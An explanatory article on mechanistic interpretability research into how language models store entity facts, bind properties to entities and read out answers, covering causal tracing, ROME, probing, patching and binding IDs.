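# How language models reason about entities: storing properties, transforming them and reading out answers

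## What is claimed about how language models reason, and how is it tested?

A large language model is a neural network that takes a passage of text and computes a probability for every fragment that could come next. It writes answers, essays and programs by repeating this step. Nearly all current models use the transformer, a design from 2017. Engineers choose the method by which a transformer learns, but they don't decide what it learns, so researchers have to examine the numbers inside a finished model to find out how it reaches an answer. They call this work mechanistic interpretability.

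Part of a language model's reasoning concerns entities, the people, places and things that a text refers to and describes. A model that completes "Alice is tall. Bob is cool. The tall character is named" with "Alice" has kept the two people and their traits apart. A model that completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with "8" has apparently used an entity, the spider, that the text doesn't name. The three-stage hypothesis is one account of how models do this. It holds that a model represents an entity's properties at predictable points in the text (placement), turns one property into another when the question requires it (transformation), and then selects the answer and raises its score as the next word (readout).

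All of this concerns a single forward pass, which is one run through the network that produces the next fragment of text. *Opening the Black Box* (Pan, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on multi-step reasoning, separates implicit reasoning, which stays within the model's internal activations, from explicit reasoning, which the model writes out as text. Written steps go back into the model as input, so a long derivation can spread over thousands of passes. A single pass allows far fewer steps in sequence, because the number of layers limits them. The hypothesis does not cover the written steps or whether they match the computation behind them.

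### Inside a transformer

The model first cuts its input into tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. "Alice is tall." comes to four: three words and a full stop. A lookup table, the embedding matrix, supplies a starting vector for each token. From there on, every token position has its own running vector, the residual stream, and each layer of the network adds to it in two moves. If h is the vector at one position, then

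h′ = h + attention(h and the vectors at earlier positions)

h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

The vector at the end of the last layer is therefore the starting vector plus everything the components have added to it. Models also rescale the vector before each step, which most analyses treat as a fixed multiplication. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes the residual stream as a shared channel through which the components exchange information.

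Only attention heads carry information between positions. Each head computes a query vector q from the current position, and a key vector k and a value vector from each position up to and including it. The head divides each dot product q·k by the square root of the vectors' dimension and normalises the results into weights that sum to one. It then uses these weights to mix the values, and adds the result to the current position. In *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) write that queries and keys determine where a head attends, while another pair of matrices determines what it copies from there.

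Attention heads cannot read from later tokens, so the vector at the token "Alice" cannot contain Alice's height, because "tall" comes later. The model can first combine the name and the height at the token "tall".

An MLP layer works on one position at a time. It multiplies the vector at that position by a matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function to each resulting number and multiplies by a second matrix. Barez and colleagues say that attention mostly routes and combines information across positions, while MLP layers often transform features and retrieve facts. The division is not strict, because an attention head also applies a matrix to whatever it copies and so can change information while moving it.

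At the last position, after the last layer, the unembedding matrix turns the vector into one score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then converts these scores into probabilities. Because the vector is a sum and unembedding is a matrix multiplication, *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) can write each logit as the sum of a direct contribution from every head, every MLP layer and the starting vector. This makes it possible to calculate how much a particular head directly added to the score of "8".

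The working assumption is that many concepts, which researchers call features, correspond to directions in the vector space rather than to single entries of the vector, which seldom match anything a person would recognise. On this view, h is roughly a weighted sum of feature directions, and its projection onto the "tall" direction measures how strongly it "contains" tallness. A model may also hold far more features than its vectors have dimensions by using directions that are nearly at right angles (superposition). Barez and colleagues regard linear directions as a useful approximation rather than a law, because some features are curved or spread over several interacting subspaces. Most of the tools below look for straight directions and can miss properties with other shapes.

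### Three claims that can fail separately

The hypothesis combines findings from several lines of work and has no standard statement or single author. Pan and colleagues write that the field still lacks a unified mechanistic theory. This makes it especially important to state what each part of the hypothesis predicts.

Placement is the claim that one can predict which token positions a model uses to represent an entity's properties. *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models* (2021), an early source, examined texts about beakers of coloured liquid. A beaker's contents could be recovered from the tokens that mention it, while tokens for a different beaker did barely better than a baseline with no language model. *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) locates information about a group of connected entities on the group's last entity token. *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop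 reasoning* (2025) examines questions that chain several relations, such as the teacher of a person's advisor, and reports that only the final token before the answer consistently encodes all the unstated people in between.

These are three different positions. Each is predictable for its own kind of prompt, but if any position can count as predictable once an experiment has found it, no result could refute the claim. A fair test specifies the position before the experiment. It would count against placement if changing the vector there did not affect the answer while the same change elsewhere did, or if the position where the change affects the answer varied between prompts of the same form.

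The transformation claim is that the model computes a new property from one it already represents. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic*, found that for tasks such as naming a country's capital, a key part of the mechanism was a vector that MLP layers typically add to the residual stream. *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (2025) describes how such a computation shows up in the residual stream. When a model computes y = f(x), x becomes readable first and then y, with a crossover between them.

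Two observations would count against the claim. The first is that the input property has no causal role, because the model has learned a direct association between words in the question and the answer. Pan and colleagues review a good deal of evidence for such shortcuts. The second is that the answer is already among the properties stored for the entity. For example, if the model's representation of a spider includes its eight legs from the start, the model can retrieve the answer without transforming another property.

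Readout is the claim that components acting on the final position, late in the forward pass, pick out the answer and raise its logit. The claim would be wrong if the answer's score grew gradually from contributions across the network, with no component selecting it, or if disabling the components thought to select it made no difference. Readout can also fail even when the earlier steps work. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) gives a small counterexample in which a model always gives its top score to the same option, even though the score of the second option determines the right answer exactly, so the information is present in the scores but doesn't change the model's top choice.

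The word "stages" also implies that the three happen in that order. If they do, replacing the input property should stop working at an earlier layer than replacing the answer does.

### The two prompts, stage by stage

While the model processes "tall", a head should bring in information from "Alice", so that the vector at "tall" or at the full stop after it represents the person and the trait together. The same should happen for Bob and "cool". At the final token, "named", the vector should represent that a name comes next and that it belongs to whoever is tall. A head at that position forms a query that matches the key at Alice's sentence and copies her name forward, and the unembedding then gives "Alice" the highest score. How the model attaches the trait to the right person is known as the binding problem, which is a large subject of its own. This prompt requires almost no transformation,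 since going from "tall" to "Alice" is a lookup, so success would be evidence only for placement and readout.

Hugging Face's explainer *J-Space* divides the spider prompt into two hops, from spinning webs to a spider and from a spider to eight legs. The vector at "webs" is the first that can draw on the whole description, so that is the earliest place to expect a representation of a spider, and "is" is the other candidate. Deeper layers should then turn spider into eight, and the last layers should raise the score of "8". If so, replacing the spider with another animal midway should change the number, and in an Anthropic experiment, swapping in "ant" did produce "6". The hypothesis doesn't specify whether the appearance of "spider" counts as placement or transformation, so a researcher could count the same observation as support for either claim. Because the prompt never names the spider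 and the model has to infer it before representing it anywhere, it is cleaner to treat the first hop as a transformation whose result is then held at a particular position.

### Four ways of looking

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict a property from a model's internal vectors. For example, they could train one on many character descriptions and check whether it outputs "tall" for the vector at the full stop after "Alice is tall". Probes are usually linear, which limits how much they can compute themselves. A more powerful probe may work out the property from other information in the vector, or exploit noise. As a safeguard, Barez and colleagues describe training a second probe on random labels. If it does nearly as well, the first probe's accuracy is little evidence about the model.

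Activation patching replaces an internal vector with the corresponding vector from another prompt, runs the rest of the pass, and measures how the output changes. Bogdan and Lindsey (2026), in *Slot Machines*, did this over 200 trials with lists of six characters. In one prompt Alice is tall and Carol is funny, and in the other the two traits are swapped. When they copied the vectors of both characters' sentences from the second prompt into the first, the completion of "The tall character is named" moved from Alice towards Carol. Altering two characters instead of one keeps a tall character in the list, so only the pairing changes.

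Researchers can isolate a circuit, a subset of the network that carries out a given task, by repeating patching over many components and connections. An ideal circuit would be small, necessary for the behaviour and sufficient to produce it. Barez and colleagues note that circuits rarely meet all three criteria at once and typically explain 60 to 80 percent of the variation in behaviour.

Steering adds a chosen direction v to a vector while the model runs, so that h becomes h + αv, where α sets the strength. Researchers often compute v by subtracting the average vector for one condition from the average for another. For example, one could subtract the average for tall characters from the average for cool ones, add the result at Alice's sentence, and check whether the model stops naming her as the tall one. In one experiment, Bogdan and Lindsey scaled their steering vectors to a tenth of full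 size because stronger ones disrupted the model. They also compared steering in each direction with steering in the opposite direction, to separate a specific effect from general disruption.

The logit lens applies the unembedding to a middle layer to show which token the model would output if every later block, in Hugging Face's words, "contributed no further update". On the spider prompt, one would look for "spider" among the top tokens at some middle layer, before "8" becomes the top token. The method assumes that middle layers use the same coordinates as the last one, which is less true of earlier layers. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, the Anthropic work behind the ant experiment, introduces a correction called the Jacobian lens. It estimates how a change at a given layer would shift the model's present and later outputs, averaged over a thousand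 ordinary prompts, and uses that estimate to translate the layer's vector before unembedding it.

### Present is not the same as used

Probes and the logit lens show that an observer can recover a piece of information from a model's activations. Patching and steering test whether the model's output depends on that information. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) gives the standard account of this difference, which is that the probe and the model are separate systems, so a probe's good performance doesn't show that the model uses the information.

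Language models carry information that they do not use, partly because they process text in one direction. A model processes "Alice is tall" before any question arrives, so it has to keep information for many questions that are never asked. *What do your logits know?* (2026) cites studies in which probes recovered sentence structure from the residual stream, and even the correct answer to a question that the model then answered incorrectly.

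Bogdan and Lindsey found that a probe could recover a character's trait from the tokens of the next character. But when they asked the model to name the tall character in a list where Bob followed Alice, patching Alice's sentence affected the answer and patching Bob's did not. The comparison is not perfectly matched, because the probe came from long character descriptions and the patches from short lists. However, patching Bob's tokens did shift the answer when the question was who came after Alice, which shows that they carry something about her in the short lists too. Calling information "unused" therefore means only that the model did not use it for the question being asked.

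*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* finds the same dependence on the task. Given a Spanish passage, the word "Spanish" was readable inside the model whether the task was to name the language, name a famous author who wrote in it, or continue the text. Swapping the internal direction for Spanish with the one for French changed the reported language and changed the author to Victor Hugo, but the continuation stayed in fluent Spanish. Across eight passages, the language was about equally readable under every task, but this representation affected the answer only under some of them.

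*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) looked for this mismatch within probes. It split the model's activations into features and compared those a probe relies on with those that influence the model. Removing features that belonged to both groups flipped the model's output far more often than removing the same number that only the probe relied on. A probe can therefore help find features that influence the model, but its weights alone do not show which of the features it relies on do so.

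Probes can also miss information that affects the answer. In image models that count objects, *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) identified middle-layer positions where patching changed the count, although probes could recover little about the count there. A probe's failure is therefore weak evidence that a position is irrelevant. Patching shows that a vector matters, but not which information in it matters. For example, the vector at Alice's full stop also encodes that a sentence has ended. In better experiments, researchers therefore change one property, hold the rest fixed and predict a specific new answer ("Carol" or "6"), not just a worse one.

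Failed interventions need the most careful interpretation, because transformers often keep the same information in more than one place. Barez and colleagues warn that if removing a property leaves a model's behaviour unchanged, this does not show that the model ignores the property. If a patch at Alice's sentence had done nothing, the placement claim might have been wrong about the position, or a second copy elsewhere might have supplied the answer. Patching both places at once would distinguish these explanations, but only if the experimenter knows where the second copy is.

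## Where does a model store what it knows about a named entity?

The sentence "Alice is tall" gives a model the property it needs to answer a question about Alice. But when a model continues "Michael Jordan plays the sport of" with "basketball", the sport has to come from its weights, the numbers that training fixed. Asking where the model stores this fact can mean asking which weights hold it, or at which token and layer it appears in the residual stream when the model reads the name. Researchers can identify the tokens and layers fairly well but know much less about the weights, and some of the disputes in this field come from treating the two questions as one.

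"Michael" and "Jordan" are separate tokens that many other people share, so neither token alone identifies the basketball player. The earliest position where the model can combine them is "Jordan".

### Tracing a fact to the last token of a name

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, developed causal tracing, a form of activation patching that repairs a damaged prompt. They wrote each fact as a subject, a relation and an object, such as the Space Needle, its city and Seattle, and ran the model three times:

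- In the clean run, the model reads the prompt normally and the researchers record every internal vector.
- In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the starting vectors of the subject's tokens, which usually destroys the answer.
- In the restoration run, they repeat the corrupted run but put back one clean vector, at one token and one layer, and let the rest of the computation proceed.

The indirect effect of that vector is the probability it recovers:

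indirect effect = P(object, corrupted run with one clean vector) − P(object, corrupted run)

Across 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single vector at layer 15, on the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points. Restoring late layers at the end of the prompt also had a large effect, as expected, because the model produces its prediction there. At the name's last token, restoring MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention outputs recovered only 1.6.

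From this, Meng and colleagues proposed that MLP layers in the middle of the network take in a vector that identifies the subject and add remembered properties to it, which attention later copies to the end of the prompt. They tested the idea by editing weights. If the second matrix W of an MLP layer works as a memory, then multiplying it by a key k that stands for the subject should return a value v that encodes the subject's properties. Their method, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), writes in a new pair k\*, v\*:

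Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ

C describes how keys vary in ordinary text, and Λ is proportional to v\* − Wk\*, the gap between the new value and what the memory returned before. The edited matrix returns exactly v\* for the key k\* and changes other pairs as little as possible. One such edit can make the model place the Space Needle in Paris. On a standard set of 10,000 facts, the edited model gave the new answer 99.8 percent of the time. Ordinary fine-tuning of one layer reached 99.6 percent, so a successful edit is weak evidence that the edited layer stored the old fact.

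*Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022) repeated the tracing on GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model. It found that attention in the earliest layers also had an effect at the last subject token, probably because the model joins the pieces of the name there.

### Enrichment, propagation and extraction

Like other forms of patching, causal tracing does not show what a vector contains or how its contents reach the answer. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) studied both questions in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*. For each model, they used about 1,200 facts that it completed correctly.

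The first experiment used a method called attention knockout to stop the final position from attending to chosen tokens over a window of several layers. Blocking attention to the subject in the middle and upper layers lowered the answer's probability by up to 60 percent. Blocking attention to the other words, which express the relation ("is owned by"), lowered it by 35 to 45 percent, and this effect peaked at earlier layers. The final position therefore takes in information about the relation before information about the subject, and this held for different word orders.

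Geva and colleagues applied the logit lens at the last subject token to see what the subject's vector contains by then, and took the 50 highest-scoring tokens. For "Iron Man" these included "Marvel", "armor" and "Stark". They then measured what share of the 50 also appear in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject, after removing common words, and called this the attributes rate. It rose through the layers to nearly 50 percent, whereas the average of the name's starting vectors gave 4.1 percent in GPT-2 and 11.5 percent in GPT-J. Deleting the output of ten consecutive early MLP layers at that token cut the rate in GPT-2 by about 88 percent, while deleting attention outputs cut it by less than 30 percent. They call this build-up of attributes subject enrichment. When the name comes before the relation, enrichment happens before the model has any information about which attribute the prompt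 will ask for.

The measure can overstate what a model knows about an entity, because it counts related words rather than facts. The top tokens for Sukarno, the first president of Indonesia, include "Thailand" and "Bangkok". Geva and colleagues argue that the logit lens's weakness in early layers is unlikely to explain such a steady rise on its own.

The last step is extraction. For 68.2 percent of the facts in GPT-2, the attention output that some layer added to the final position had the model's eventual answer as its top token. MLP outputs did this for only 31.3 percent. The answer ranked about 1,000th on average in the subject's own vector, so the attention heads were not just passing on whatever was most prominent there. The extraction rate fell by up to half when the heads received an early version of the subject's vector instead, which shows that extraction also depended on enrichment.

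In 30.2 percent of the extraction events in GPT-2, and 39.3 percent in GPT-J, the matrices of an attention head mapped a token of the subject's name to the answer. Some facts therefore seem to be stored in the weights of attention heads as well as in MLP layers. This is good evidence of where facts are stored, but it makes transformation harder to separate from readout, because one head can turn a subject into its attribute and deliver the result in the same operation.

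### How an athlete's name becomes a sport

Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2023) narrowed the problem to one attribute in one model in *Fact Finding*, a series of posts from Google DeepMind. They gave Pythia 2.8B prompts such as "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of" for 1,500 athletes in baseball, basketball and American football. Before each prompt, they put a similar line about golf to indicate that the answer should be a sport. To limit lucky guesses, they kept only athletes for whom the model put more than half its probability on the right sport.

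Google DeepMind worked backwards from the answer. Only a few components at the final position had much direct effect on the scores of the three sports, and the most important attention heads mostly attended to the last token of the name. The most important of these was head 20 in layer 16. Multiplying the matrices this head uses to copy information by the unembedding vectors for the three sports gives a linear classifier that needs no training. When Google DeepMind replaced the model from layer 16 onwards with this classifier, applied at the last name token, accuracy fell only from 100 to 98 percent. By layer 16, the last name token therefore already contains the sport in a form that a linear classifier can extract.

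They then applied the classifier to earlier layers, and by layer 6 it was right about 90 percent of the time. Removing all the text before the name made little difference, so the model looks up the sport whenever it reads the name, whether or not the text is about sport. Attention also mattered little from layer 2 onwards, and replacing its outputs with their averages left only a stack of MLP layers working on one vector to do the lookup. With both simplifications, layers 2 to 6 were enough for 85 percent accuracy, and adding later layers raised it to 94 percent.

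The remaining layers, 0 and 1, join the parts of the name. Their attention heads copy the vector of "Michael" to the position of "Jordan" and add it to the vector already there. The copy arrives in a different subspace, so "Duncan" as a first name is represented differently from "Duncan" as a surname. For two-token names, the team replaced this whole stage with a sum of two table entries, one for the first name and one for the surname, with a modest loss of accuracy. At this point the vector contains little more information about the sport than the separate tokens do.

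For Michael Jordan, the first two layers combine the tokens of the name, the next five MLP layers write "basketball" into the vector at "Jordan", and an attention head in layer 16 carries it to the end of the prompt. This agrees with what Geva and colleagues found. It is about the clearest case we have of locating where a model stores a fact, though it covers only one attribute with three possible values.

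### What happens inside the lookup

The five MLP layers have to do something that no linear function can. Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan both played basketball, but that is no reason to think that a "Michael Duncan" does. If a score f is just the sum of a part for the first name and a part for the surname, then

f(Michael Jordan) + f(Tim Duncan) = f(Michael Duncan) + f(Tim Jordan)

and high scores for the two real players force a high score on at least one invented one. A single neuron can avoid this. For example, max(0, is_Michael + is_Jordan − 1) is positive only when both parts of the name are present, which makes it a logical AND.

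The simplest hypothesis, which the team named single-step detokenization, was that many neurons each compute such an AND directly from the name's tokens and output everything the model knows about the person. Google DeepMind rejected it after three tests. If the neurons worked in parallel, cutting the connections between the five MLP layers would not hurt performance, but it clearly did. If each neuron output all the facts about a person, the same neurons would matter for every fact. Across nine facts about Michael Jordan, however, a neuron's importance for one fact barely predicted its importance for another, except for two facts whose answers were both years. The hypothesis also implies that the neurons feeding the extracting head compute the AND themselves, but at the median only about 23 percent of the effect arose in the neuron itself, and the rest came from earlier layers.

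The team's other hypothesis, hash and lookup, was that the first few MLP layers scramble each name into a nearly unique code, so that "Michael Jordan" no longer resembles "Michael Smith", and that later neurons respond to the codes of, for example, all baseball players. The strong form of this hypothesis predicts that a probe cannot find the sport during the scrambling and then suddenly can. Probe accuracy instead improved fairly smoothly, with a larger step between layers 4 and 5. The MLP layers also produced larger outputs for known names than for unknown combinations of the same tokens, a difference that pure scrambling would not cause. In favour of the hypothesis, the MLP outputs went 60 to 70 percent of the way towards fully breaking the additive pattern in the equation above. A weaker version of the hypothesis survives, but the team admits that it is extremely hard to falsify.

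One neuron, in layer 5, was fairly interpretable. It was more active for baseball players and raised the score of "baseball", but it was also active on unrelated text, such as the word "External" in Wikipedia's "External Links".

Nanda and colleagues came to doubt that there was much more structure to find. A model that solves a task by a general rule must compute the quantities that the rule uses, and researchers can look for those. But almost no rule links athletes to their sports, since knowing one athlete's sport barely helps predict another's, so there is little reason to expect meaningful steps between the name and the sport. They recommend treating the early MLP layers as a lookup table for whole names and studying the output. The argument is reasonable, but they made it after failing to find such steps. The study also used only 1,500 facts to investigate five layers of about 10,000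 neurons each, so many mechanisms would fit, and the team did not rule out a more orderly one. In *Stuffing MLPs Full of Facts*, Dugan, Garcia and colleagues (2025) still describe the mechanisms of fact storage as unclear, and they build MLPs that store chosen facts instead of analyzing trained ones.

In *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026) looked for "entity cells", single MLP neurons that respond strongly and consistently to one entity across different questions about it. For 99 percent of the 200 popular entities they tested in Qwen2.5-7B, the best candidate was in the first six layers. Multiplying the activation of Barack Obama's neuron by −3 cut the model's recall of facts about him to 12 percent of its normal level but barely affected its recall of facts about Donald Trump. Of the 200 neurons, 131 passed a test of this kind. An entity's neuron usually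 responded to misspellings of its name too and, in some examples, to acronyms and translations.

They also ran the experiment in reverse. They replaced the name in a question with "X", set the vector at that position to an average over many entities, and switched on one entity's neuron. On 109 questions that the model could answer with the real name, the right answer was in its top five 63.3 percent of the time, compared with 1.8 percent when they switched on another entity's neuron instead.

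Both interventions are strong. Multiplying by −3 pushes the vector in the opposite direction instead of just removing the neuron's contribution. The reverse experiment started from a vector that already looked like an entity and used a strength tuned for each entity. The causal effects were also weaker in the six other models tested. Still, for many famous entities in this model, one early neuron seems to give access to a whole set of facts, a more orderly arrangement than the athlete study found in Pythia. The two results are compatible, because finding a neuron that identifies Obama does not explain how later layers get from Obama to his spouse.

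### Birth years as directions

Some properties, such as birth year, lie on a scale instead of falling into a few categories as sports do. In *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models*, Heinzerling and Inui (2024) tested whether models represent such properties on a scale too. For each property, they took 1,000 popular entities and recorded the vector at the last token of each name, about a third of the way through Llama 2 13B. They then used partial least squares, a form of regression that looks for the few directions most closely related to an outcome, to predict the number that the model itself gave when asked. Seven directions in the 5,120-dimensional space accounted for 91 percent of the variation in birth years. The regression also predicted death year, population, latitude and longitude well (at least 79 percent), but it was much less accurate for elevation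 (43 percent).

They then steered the model along single directions, at and around the name, to see whether the answer changed. Llama 2 correctly gives 1902 as the birth year of the philosopher Karl Popper. Adding increasing amounts of one direction changed the answer to 1929, 1957, 1968 and then 2012, and subtracting it changed the answer to 1880. Across 100 entities not used to find the directions, the rank correlation between the size of the edit and the year was 0.84, where 1 would mean that the answers always rose with the edit.

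The effect is monotonic, but calling it linear would be too strong because the answers move in jumps. The same method changed the model's answer for the population of Zittau, a German town, from 40,000 to 7.5 billion. How easily a property could be predicted was also a poor guide to how regularly it responded to edits. Elevation was the hardest property to predict but responded very regularly (0.88), while population was easy to predict and responded less regularly (0.65).

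The directions are not very specific either. Moving an entity along the birth-year direction also shifted its death year, with a correlation of 0.68. Some of this is expected, since people live for a limited time, but the average side effect across all properties was 0.58, compared with 0.85 for the intended effect. In the smaller Llama 2 7B, the two values were closer, at 0.53 and 0.65. Heinzerling and Inui suggest that models may partly rely on a general scale from small to large and use the question to convert it into years or metres. The paper leaves open whether a model uses these directions to compare two people's ages.

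### Does the vector identify the entity?

All this work assumes that the vector at a name's last token represents the entity. Two 2025 studies tested this more directly.

Morand, Mothe and Piwowarski (2025), in *On the Representations of Entities in Auto-regressive Large Language Models*, tested whether a model could regenerate a full name from that one vector. They fed the vector back into the model as if it were an input token, together with a second vector trained to prompt the model to write out the name. The best models reproduced up to 65 percent of names exactly, compared with 9 percent of random three-token sequences, so models treat names differently from arbitrary strings of tokens. A name's frequency in the training data affected the results more than its length did.

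Phi-2, one of the best models, went from 64 to 93 percent when it was also given the original text. Morand and colleagues conclude that the last token does not generally store the whole name, and that the usual assumption about it is too strong. Averaging the vectors of all the name's tokens made names easier to regenerate but made it harder to get from a landmark to its country. This suggests that the last token is a better place to look for facts about an entity than for its spelling.

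Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025), in *On Entity Identification in Language Models*, tested whether a model's vectors for different mentions of one entity end up close together. "Georgia" can be a country or an American state, and one team can have several names. They measured how well clusters of vectors matched the real entities, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. Five models scored 0.8 to 0.9 on ambiguous names and 0.66 to 0.8 on entities with varied names. In Llama 2 7B, the score for ambiguous names rose from 0.38 before the first layer to 0.87 at layer 8, where the two Georgias had separated. Across models, separation was best about a fifth of the way through the network, which is consistent with models looking up entities early. Mentions of the same entity clustered poorly when its names had almost nothing in common, such as Saski Baskonia and Taugrés, two names for one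 basketball team.

These scores probably overstate the models' ability somewhat. Sakata and colleagues first reduced the vectors to 20 dimensions with a method that uses the correct labels to separate entities, though static word vectors scored lower after the same reduction. They also gave the model each sentence twice and measured the second mention, so the model had already seen the words that follow the name, which it would not have seen at the first mention in ordinary text.

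### Does finding a fact show where to edit it?

If causal tracing finds where a model stores a fact, edits should work best there. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested this on 652 facts in GPT-J and found little relationship between tracing effects and editing success. Editing methods usually change layers 4 to 9 because tracing effects are, on average, largest in early layers. Many individual facts had their strongest effect elsewhere, such as in layers 16 to 20, but editing still worked on them. At layer 6, ROME's default, the correlation between a fact's tracing effect and the success of the edit was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7 percent of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8 percent.

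The result also held for other editing methods, for a second model, and for stricter measures, such as whether the edit carried over to paraphrases. These checks matter because ROME scored above 96 percent at every layer Hase and colleagues tried except the last, which may have left little variation to explain. They also tried edits with goals closer to tracing, such as erasing the fact or strengthening it. Tracing results helped most when the edit made the model give the right answer from a noise-damaged name, as tracing does, but even then they explained only about 3 percent more of the variation.

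Hase and colleagues argue that tracing and editing measure different things, not that tracing is wrong. Tracing shows where activations carry a fact, while editing shows where a change to the weights can alter the output. An edit at one layer can override what several others add to the residual stream. In a comment on the athlete study, Nanda described ROME as ["inserting louder facts that drown out the old ones"]. On that view, the result undermines the use of successful edits as proof that a fact was in a given layer, which is how Meng and colleagues had used ROME. They had also guessed that any middle MLP layer could hold any fact equally well. If so, edits should succeed at many layers, and a successful edit cannot show which layer held the fact.

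Geva and colleagues, who cite this puzzle as a motivation for their work, found facts spread over many early MLP layers and some attention heads, which is a further reason not to expect one location. Bau Lab's *Factual Association*, a course page from the research group of one of ROME's creators, likewise draws the lesson from the critique that many parameters and layers take part in recalling a fact.

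The dispute is much more about layers and weights than about token positions. Hase and colleagues accept that tracing helped reveal the role of the last subject token, and that ROME works better on average when applied at that token than at others. They add that comparing tokens fact by fact, as they did for layers, would provide stronger evidence.

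## How does a model attach a stated property to the right entity?

A model that reads "a green square and a blue circle" has to represent which colour goes with which shape, as well as the colours and shapes themselves, because "a blue square and a green circle" contains the same four features. This is the binding problem, which psychologists also study in human vision.

The pairing of "green" with "square" is new in each text, so the weights can't store it as they store Michael Jordan's sport. The model has to build the pairing in the residual stream as it reads. The evidence suggests that models usually give the two words matching markers and compare the markers when a question arrives, rather than directly copying "green" into the vector at "square", which comes later in the sentence.

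### Binding IDs

Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How Do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, studied short prompts that place Alice in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand, and then ask which city one of them lives in. They proposed that the model gives each pair an abstract marker, the binding ID, and adds it to the vectors of both members:

vector at entity e in pair k = f_E(e) + b_E(k)

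vector at attribute a in pair k = f_A(a) + b_A(k)

Here f_E(e) represents the person and f_A(a) the country. Each pair also has two different marker vectors, b_E(k) for the person and b_A(k) for the country, which depend only on the pair's number, k. To answer a question about Alice, the model selects the country whose marker belongs to the same pair as hers.

In the first test, Feng and Steinhardt ran LLaMA 30B on a second prompt with other people and countries, such as one beginning with Carol and Japan. They replaced the vectors at "France" in the first prompt with those at "Japan" and left everything else unchanged. When they asked about Alice, the model favoured Tokyo. If the vectors at "Japan" had encoded Carol's identity, no country should have been linked to Alice after the swap. The result is consistent with the vectors encoding "Japan" and "first pair".

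In a second test, Feng and Steinhardt checked whether the model simply matches words that are close together. LLaMA applies information about a token's position when attention compares queries with keys, so researchers can change a token's apparent position without changing its vector. They gradually shifted the apparent positions of the two names until the names had traded places, then did the same with the countries. The model kept the original pairings, though it gave somewhat higher scores to countries in later positions, whoever they belonged to. The accuracy figures below correct for this bias.

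The third test is the most direct, because it changes only the markers. Subtracting the average vector for first-pair countries from the average for second-pair countries cancels the countries themselves and leaves the difference between the markers:

Δ_A = b_A(2) − b_A(1)

Feng and Steinhardt estimated this difference from 500 samples. They added it to the vector at "France" and subtracted it from the vector at "Thailand", which should swap the two markers and make the model place Alice in Bangkok. They did the same for the names. Swapping the markers for both countries and names at once should restore the original pairing, since the markers then match again.

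| Markers exchanged | Original answer, first person | Original answer, second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 100% |
| Countries only | 0% | 3% |
| Names only | 0% | 1% |
| Countries and names | 97% | 99% |

Random vectors of the same length left accuracy at 97 percent or higher, so the direction of the change matters, not just its size. Exchanging the markers also affected further reasoning. In a harder task, LLaMA 65B had to work out Elizabeth's city and then find the favourite colour of the person who lives there. Exchanging either set of markers cut accuracy from 73–79 percent to 24–28 percent. There were two possible answers, so a score that far below half means the model usually gave the other person's colour.

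Markers estimated from other tasks also work for people and countries, though less well. In a version of the task with three pairs, Feng and Steinhardt removed the original markers, and accuracy fell to about chance (a third). Adding markers from sentences about coloured shapes raised it to 71 percent, and adding markers from sentences about food raised it to 80 percent, compared with 88 percent for the task's own markers. Markers from prompts that list all the people before all the countries worked almost as well as the originals (87 percent), so a pair does not have to appear in the same sentence for the model to mark it. In the Pythia and LLaMA families, exchanging markers worked more reliably in larger models.

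### What the marker encodes

Because the same difference vector works for any names and countries, the marker must encode something that all first pairs share, most obviously their order. *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models* (2024) identified a small subspace of the model's vectors that mainly encodes order, and changing a vector within this subspace changed which attribute the model assigned to an entity. Later work calls this kind of marker an ordering ID. It encodes, for example, that an entity is the second person in the text.

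This is consistent with the second test, in which moving the words had no effect. By the time attention compares the words, their vectors already contain "first" or "second", and changing their apparent position does not erase that information.

The subspace study examined only questions that give an entity and ask for its attribute. It also did not determine how the model creates the ordering IDs or which components use them.

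### Four groups of heads for finding a box

Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, had already traced part of this process in Llama-7B. They gave the model a list of seven boxes ("The apple is in box F, the computer is in Box Q…") and asked it to complete "Box F contains the". To find the relevant attention heads, they replaced what one head passes to another with values from an unrelated prompt and measured how far the probability of "apple" fell. Starting with the heads that directly affect the output and working backwards, they found four groups. In the order in which information passes through them, these are:

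1. Five "structure reader" heads act at the first mention of "F" and collect information from that part of the list.
2. Twenty "position detector" heads act at "F" in the question and pick up this information.
3. Seven "position transmitter" heads carry it to the final token.
4. Forty "value fetcher" heads at the final token use it to attend to "apple", and copy the word forward.

The total of 72 counts a head more than once if it acts at several tokens. When Prakash and colleagues replaced the outputs of all other heads with their averages, accuracy stayed at the full model's 66 percent. Random circuits of the same size scored about zero, and guessing among the seven objects would give 14 percent.

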